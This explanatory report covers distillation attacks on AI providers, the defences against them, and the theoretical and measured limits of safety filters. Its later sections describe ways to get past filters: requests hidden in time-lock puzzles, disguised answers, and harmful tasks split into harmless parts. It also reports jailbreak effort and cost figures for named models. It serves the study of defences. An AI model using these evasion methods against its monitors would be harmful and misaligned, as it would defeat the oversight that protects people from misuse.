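Making 16 million exchanges in 30 days requires about 530 accounts if each is limited to 1,000 a day, about 5,300 if the limit is 100, and about 53,000 if it is ten. Anthropic has described one proxy network (a service that resells access through accounts it controls) that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Only the limit of ten a day would have required more accounts than that network had, and almost no business could use an API with such a low limit.

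Some accounts may have been used far more than the average, though. In the February disclosure, Anthropic said that Moonshot AI used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall figure. Use within a campaign could be even more uneven. If 1,200 of the 24,000 accounts had made 90% of the exchanges, they would have averaged 12,000 each and the others only about 70. A limit might then have caught most of the traffic, at least until the operators spread it more evenly.

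OpenAI's case is different because the total was only 16,000 requests, which a single account with a limit of 4,000 requests a minute could have sent in four minutes. The operators presumably used thousands of accounts to avoid attention, not to get around a rate limit, and OpenAI had to recognise a pattern that the accounts shared.

### Finding and disrupting the campaigns

A provider cannot identify distillation from a single request for a recipe, but if 300 accounts together send 50,000 such requests in the same template, working through one cuisine after another, somebody is probably building a data set. Anthropic lists three signs of this: a huge volume of requests in a few narrow areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that is especially valuable for training a model.

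A high volume of repetitive requests doesn't prove wrongdoing, because authorised distillation can look the same. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that some providers, including OpenAI, offer business customers tools for distilling their models. A classifier can therefore detect misuse more easily by looking for attempts to extract protected reasoning, which ordinary customers seldom have a reason to make.

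Anthropic built a two-stage classifier for distillation attempts. The company puts the classifier's false positive rate at under 0.1%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI trains its models to resist extraction and runs classifiers on prompts and outputs. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that these output checks now cover the data a model sends to software tools as well as the text it shows the user.

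Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September it resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge alone may not deter much. The September threat report describes one company that tested over 12,000 extraction requests, found a few that worked, and used them in a larger campaign. At half a cent per request, the test would cost about $60. Proxy services also often pay with stolen cards or use stolen API keys, so the victims are billed instead.

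When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after they started an attack, according to 许. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. These totals don't measure how much copying the bans prevent, since a high number could mean that replacement accounts are easy to open.

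The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, heavy use relative to the subscription, and business-scale volume. A legitimate start-up may show all three signs on the day it launches a product. Identity checks can help to distinguish such customers from distillation campaigns, and Anthropic has tightened verification for start-ups, educational accounts and security research programmes, which fraudsters exploited most often.

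Providers also share evidence. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI sent information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One provider's discovery can help several investigations because the accused companies use some of the same suppliers. For example, some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

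### Altering suspect answers

The US agencies advise providers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. A copier who is refused learns that the provider has noticed something, whereas a slightly worse answer may go into the training data and do some damage. The copier may still notice the alteration. According to the same advisory, the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of what they collect, partly to detect countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* accordingly treats how easily an alteration can be detected as part of the design problem.

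False positives are a more serious objection. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the travel agency's 10,000 daily questions. If the provider blocks those ten requests, the agency's program gets an error and can retry or pass the customer to a person. If the provider alters the answers, ten customers a day may get slightly wrong advice about visas or connections, and nobody at the agency will know. The people whose requests Moonshot AI and DeepSeek relayed to Claude would have received altered answers too.

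Altering only the reasoning would be less dangerous than altering the answer, but it would mislead customers who use the reasoning to check the answer. Visible refusals seem the better choice for a provider whose customers act on the model's output.

### Binding reasoning to its conversation and account

Providers can also make protected reasoning harder to expose. When Claude reasons before answering, Anthropic's API returns that reasoning to the developer's program in encrypted form. The program sends it back with the next message so the model can continue where it stopped. Whoever runs the program controls the conversation between the two messages.

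Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on reasoning that developers send back to the API. The API accepts a piece of reasoning only with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these differ, the API returns an error. Developers can instead choose to have the API discard the affected reasoning, and the model then answers without it.

A standard way to make such a check is a keyed hash, though Anthropic may use something else:

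code = *H*(*K*, account, conversation, reasoning)

*K* is a secret key that only the provider holds, and *H* turns all the inputs into a short code. When the reasoning comes back, the provider recalculates the code and compares it with the original. If the travel agency's system prompt includes the date, and its program updates it at midnight during a customer's chat, the codes no longer match. The API then rejects the request, although the agency has done nothing wrong.

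On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic applies the rule only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it sees most distillation abuse in new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to all accounts. The phased start gave established customers time to adapt but left coverage incomplete on the four earlier models.

On some models, Anthropic also ties reasoning to the account that created it and to accounts in the same organisation. If an unrelated account submits the reasoning, the API discards it and continues processing the request. A company therefore can't easily keep using reasoning it collected through an account that Anthropic has since banned. The check also protects honest customers, because reasoning can contain private information that isn't visible in a shared or leaked transcript.

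OpenAI has a similar rule, but according to O'Shei its API discards the reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. This is less disruptive than Anthropic's default error, but a developer may take longer to notice that the reasoning is missing.

### What the companies measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites "early evidence" that its new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the measure is the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which is now 10 to 100 times lower. Anthropic's summary of the post describes a reduction in "the rate of distillation", which is a broader claim than a drop in reasoning tokens extracted.

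After a reduction of this size, a company that once collected all the reasoning it wanted in a week would need between 10 and 100 weeks, and by then the provider would probably have released a better model. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction may be smaller. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a day, all of which Anthropic recognised, and it now recognises 5 million. The measured reduction is 95%, but if distillers take another 15 million by a route Anthropic hasn't discovered, the true reduction is 80%.

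On 20 November, OpenAI reported internal attack tests in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese summary of the announcement, gives two results from tests with six attacker models. The success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% to 0.2%, and the rate for the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. O’Shei also reports the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%, and attributes the first figure to GPT-6 Astra and the second to GPT-6.2 Astra.

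The first rate fell by a factor of 270 and the second by a factor of about 25, so reasoning about the current request is now the easier target. If a campaign made 3 million attempts a day, Alibaba's peak volume, even a 0.9% success rate would yield 27,000 pieces of reasoning a day, compared with 687,000 at the old rate. In practice the provider would ban many of the accounts first, but a well-funded company might also try attacks that the six attacker models could not.

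None of these figures measures distillation from visible answers. A company doesn't need the reasoning if it buys a hundred thousand recipes and trains on the finished text, or if it uses Claude to grade its own model's work. SenseTime's purchases of old transcripts would be hard to measure too, because the buyer never contacts the provider.

The value of protecting reasoning therefore depends on how much more a model learns from it than from a summary. 许 reports a test in which Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the second scored 71.8%. The second model failed on about 44% more problems, a substantial difference, but it still solved most of them. To judge how much it learned from the summaries, one would also need its score before this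 training.

OpenAI made a similar comparison with cybersecurity tasks. Models trained on exact reasoning generally outscored those trained on summaries and final answers, and O’Shei reports that they were still ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning removed nearly all the difference in mathematics. Security tasks may depend more on the detailed reasoning, or OpenAI may have used too little reinforcement learning to close the gap. Both companies have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning, so an independent test on coding or security tasks would be valuable.

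A drop in distillation at one provider can also overstate the effect on the accused companies. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose protections its staff considered weaker. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much computing power it has for training. If the developer can get the same number of outputs elsewhere, one provider's defences won't change the copy's abilities much.

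### Costs to honest customers

Binding reasoning to a conversation breaks some legitimate programs. Many agents shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, which Anthropic thinks is the most common reason developers will have to change their software. Others insert reminders into earlier messages or change the available tools halfway through a task. Anthropic offers its own features for summarising old messages and changing tools, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. Discarding the reasoning avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for. Leaving conversations unchanged lowers the bill slightly, because the API can reuse cached input more often.

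The charge for blocked requests is minor for most customers. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and half a cent per question, the travel agency would pay at most five cents a day for answers it didn't get. A firm that sends 10,000 large requests a day at $1.20 each would pay at most $12 a day, though it may object more to the principle of being charged than to the amount. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 95% of them, the same false positive rate means that about half of the blocked requests come from honest customers.

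Anthropic says that blocking distillers has also cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the example prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each trillion would have brought in $2 million to $10 million. The company acknowledges that this lost revenue gives providers a reason not to block distillers.

O'Shei objects most strongly to the loss of visible reasoning. Customers pay for reasoning tokens, and the reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. If customers can't read it, a faulty agent may run longer before anybody intervenes. O'Shei concedes that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable. A provider could show fuller reasoning to customers it has verified, but a single dishonest customer could pass it to someone copying the model.

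Mistaken accusations can do more damage than any of these costs. One customer complained in November 2026 that it had been wrongly accused, though its account is unverified. Such mistakes are likely at the scale on which providers now act. If OpenAI banned 20,000 accounts in a week and 1% of them belonged to honest customers, 200 customers would lose their service. Bans on whole networks add to the risk, because an honest customer may have unknowingly bought access through the same reseller as a copier.

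A customer wrongly banned for distillation has to show that it never trained a model on the answers, which is difficult. The provider could help by identifying the requests that led to the ban, but a customer that really was copying the model would then learn what to change next time.

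## Limits of filtering in principle

Better training data and faster retraining can fix many of the failures that testers find in filters. Some researchers argue that other failures would remain however well a provider built its filters. One argument is that a filter with much less computing power than the model can't detect everything the model will act on. Another is that a filter can't determine from a text alone what it means or what somebody will combine it with. Dual use is also a problem, because people with harmful and harmless purposes can send the same words.

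### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no prompt filter that uses little compute works. In their setting, developers can train the filter on real data and on the model's answers to test prompts, but the deployed filter has no access to the model's parameters. It must also let through nearly all harmless prompts, because a filter that blocked everything would stop attacks but make the model unusable.

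According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts, about as easy to run as the innocent one, that makes the model misbehave. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these harmful prompts from the innocent ones. If such a filter flags 1% of the innocent prompts, it will flag only about 1% of the harmful ones.

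The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known version, from 1996, asks for

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, and *n* is the product of two large prime numbers. The solver has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all. Take *n* = 5 × 11 = 55, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The person who set the puzzle knows the two primes and can use (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 to replace the exponent, 1,024, with its remainder after division by 40, which is 24. Since 2²⁴ also leaves a remainder of 16, the setter gets the same answer with less work. The saving is small here but enormous when *t* is a billion.

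In the proof, the solution to the puzzle unlocks a hidden request, and only the model has enough time to solve it. If solving takes ten seconds and the filter has a tenth of a second, the filter completes 1% of the squarings, which reveals nothing useful. The puzzle is encoded in choices between equally natural wordings, so the prompt reads like any other. This works only if innocent prompts are varied. If the travel agency let customers choose only from 32 preset questions, each choice would carry five bits of information, far too few to encode a puzzle.

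Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, though cryptographers have several candidates. A quantum computer could break the candidate based on squaring. Newer designs rely on a problem related to the parity problem used in Karchmer's theorem on model extraction, and may resist quantum computers.

A larger gap lies between the model in the theorem and commercial models. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for a puzzle in every prompt, solves it and follows whatever instruction it finds. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived flaws in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that once looked like a theoretical curiosity and cost its victims over $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that any commercial model behaves like the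 constructed one. Commercial models have a milder version of the same advantage over their filters, for example in reading encoded text, but the theorem doesn't measure how much that matters.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that runs for as long as the model. Ball and colleagues consider such a filter pointless, because the provider could use it in place of the model and would still have to align it. But a second copy of the model seems useful purely as a judge, since it would have a narrower task and an attacker would have to mislead both copies. The main objection is the cost of running the judge on every request. A cascade, in which a lightweight prompt filter chooses 5% of requests for the judge to read, doesn't solve this problem. The filter can't recognize the hidden requests, so only about 5% of them would reach the judge.

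Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters, but they assume that the model colludes with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. That could matter to a company that filters a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, but it matters less to a provider that trained the model itself, unless somebody tampered with the training.

Filters on answers are less limited than filters on requests, because a hidden request may still produce an answer in plain words that a filter can read. Ball and colleagues prove that answer filters can fail, even with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is itself hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They say that if harm is easy to recognise, an answer filter is trivial to build. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to this easy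 case than the business plan is.

The theorem also does not cover filters that read the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probes. OpenAI added a similar check to two of its models in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes, and the system pauses the answer if they suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then either blocks the answer or resumes it. A model that had unlocked a hidden request would have to represent it somewhere in its computations, so there would be something for a probe to detect, though the probe might still miss it.

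Rewording a prompt before the model reads it may not help either. According to Ball and colleagues, if a watermark in a text can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can survive it too. This result assumes that such robust watermarks are possible.

### Whether a text can show that it is permitted

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, base their argument on the meaning of the text instead of the computation needed to read it. They distinguish syntactic rules, which forbid particular wording, such as a list of slurs, from semantic rules, which forbid particular content, such as how films end. They make two easily confused claims about semantic rules, one about undecidability and one about disguised answers.

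A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem shows that any yes-or-no question about what a program does is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose someone asks the film provider's model to check a program that runs a calculation and prints a film's ending if the calculation ever stops. A filter that could always tell whether such a program prints the ending could also tell whether any calculation stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

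Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't technically apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limit the length of prompts and answers. Even for ideal computers, it rules out only a filter that is never wrong. A provider can refuse every program it can't clear and accept that it will refuse some harmless ones. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which people still find useful. Undecidability is a reason not to promise a perfect filter, but it doesn't determine whether a filter will miss half of all attacks or one in a million.

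The claim about disguised answers does apply to texts of limited length. If a model can disguise a forbidden answer and the reader can undo the disguise, the disguised version is as forbidden as the plain one. A filter that sees only the answer can't rule out that an innocent-looking sentence is a forbidden one in disguise. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a filter that works this way must permit either every text or none.

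This conclusion needs two strong assumptions. The model must be able to carry out any disguise a user describes, and the filter must treat the possibility of a disguise as a violation. Real filters work with probabilities and can check the prompt as well as the answer. A prompt that sets up a disguise often looks suspicious, which fits the lower rate of vulnerabilities that red-teamers found once Anthropic's classifier checked the prompt and answer together. Glukhov and colleagues respond, correctly, that a prompt can contain instructions so complicated that only running them reveals the result, but a provider can treat such instructions as a warning sign.

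Jailbreaks can leave a model's abilities almost intact, although providers have taken some comfort from the fact that disguises made Claude worse at science questions. More recently, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. The card doesn't say whether this jailbreak used a disguise. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI improved its safeguards.

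### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a weakness that would affect even a perfect filter. A user can ask for several harmless things and assemble them into something forbidden. In their example, each function in a piece of ransomware can be benign on its own. The filter would correctly allow each request because the provider permits it.

Making the filter more accurate doesn't help it catch a harmful task split into parts that are each identical to an ordinary request. Suppose the task has ten parts and the filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. The chance that it flags at least one part is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and a reviewer would probably dismiss the flag as a false alarm. If the provider cuts the false positive rate to 0.05%, the chance falls to 0.5%. Monitoring across requests can catch some of these tasks, but only those whose parts reach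 the same provider and look related.

The user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues assume the user knows this, though they note that the model might supply some of it. The more the user must already know, the less the model contributes. A public library also provides harmless facts that an expert could combine into something dangerous, and few people would call that a failure of the library. A provider should therefore care more about how much composition helps someone who couldn't have managed alone than about whether it is possible.

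A developer can avoid much of the problem by allowing only answers from an approved list. The travel agency could do this for timetable questions but not for holiday planning. Glukhov and colleagues accept that such restrictions make a model far less useful. They recommend access controls and user monitoring, as computer security specialists use for other problems without a complete solution.

### Dual use

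Suppose 1,000 people ask, in exactly the same words, how a known software flaw works. 990 are students or network defenders, and ten are attackers. A filter that reads only the question has to give all 1,000 the same score. More training can't change this, because even a perfect text classifier could learn only that 1% of the people who send this question mean harm.

The provider then has to decide whether to answer everybody or nobody. Blocking makes sense if

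*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*

where *q* is the share of senders who mean harm, *H* is the average harm that blocking one of them prevents, and *B* is the average cost of refusing a legitimate user. With *q* at 0.01, *H* has to be more than 99 times *B*. For a flaw that everyone has already patched, it probably isn't. For help with a biological weapon, *H* could be so large that blocking is right even if almost every sender is honest.

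Subjects with few legitimate uses should therefore be easier to protect, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The speaker attributed the difference to the effort that companies have put into a narrow set of dangers, so dual use may explain only part of it. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 also fit the pattern. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, though the two sets may not have been equally hard.

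To separate people who send identical text, a provider needs information from outside the text. Suppose it verifies 900 of the 990 legitimate users and none of the attackers. It can answer the verified users. Among the remaining 100 people, *q* is now 10%, so blocking them makes sense if *H* is more than nine times *B*. A user's claim in the prompt to be a network defender wouldn't separate them, because an attacker can type the same claim.

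OpenAI has moved in this direction by making some answers depend on who is asking. It reserves some cybersecurity help in GPT-5.6, such as large-scale searches for vulnerabilities by AI agents, for people with verified access. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company initially planned to give only a small group of testers access to its next model, GPT-6 Astra, for advanced cybersecurity work. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

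Context can help where identity is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the conversation as a whole can reveal a harmful intention, though typically no single message does. OpenAI also combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations. Its API has an optional field that businesses like the travel agency can use to identify the customer behind each request, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the agency.

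A user's identity is only a proxy for their intentions, because a qualified security researcher can also misuse a tool. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

For these reasons, a perfect filter is out of reach, and the NCSC similarly argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. These arguments can't be used to predict how long a particular filter will withstand attacks, so it has to be tested. In late 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests in which adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences they examined.

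Other tests suggest that breaking the best-defended systems now takes much more work. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. An expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one took a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

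The institute's more recent results concern cybersecurity. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team had got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing so far.

| System tested | Subject | Effort to find a jailbreak | Conditions |
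|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | The weakness was already public |
| Later of the two systems | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | The expert had to develop a new jailbreak |
| Newest ChatGPT, reported in May 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 6 hours | Not stated in detail |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours | Testers saw the monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording and live classifier labels |

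These figures don't form a single trend. The 40-fold increase comes from only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The GPT-5.6 testers had information that a real attacker would lack, so an outsider would probably take longer to carry out a similar attack. But their jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact, and the institute expected to find more jailbreaks after OpenAI had dealt with the ones it reported.

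More capable models aren't automatically more robust either. In a public competition that the institute analysed, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences. It also says that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that its monitor doesn't. This is a practical form of the imbalance in Ball and colleagues' theorem.

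The value of extra effort depends on how quickly the provider responds. If an attacker takes *S* days to find a jailbreak, and the provider takes *F* days to notice and fix it, the attacker has access for a share of the time equal to

*F* / (*S* + *F*)

assuming that the attacker starts again after every fix. Suppose the attacker works seven hours a day and a fix takes two days. If each jailbreak takes ten minutes to find, the attacker has access about 99% of the time. At seven hours the share is still 67%. At 100 hours, the time one red-teamer needed to beat Anthropic's exchange classifier on all eight questions, it falls to 12%. The provider could also keep the search time at seven hours and cut the fix to a quarter of a day, which would reduce the share to 20%.

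An attacker can also choose a different model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak.

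The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards are worthwhile even if they only delay misuse, because the delay gives governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. The delay lasts only until an attacker can get the same help from a less protected model. A $14,000 barrier around one model is therefore worth much less if a $300 alternative is nearly as capable.
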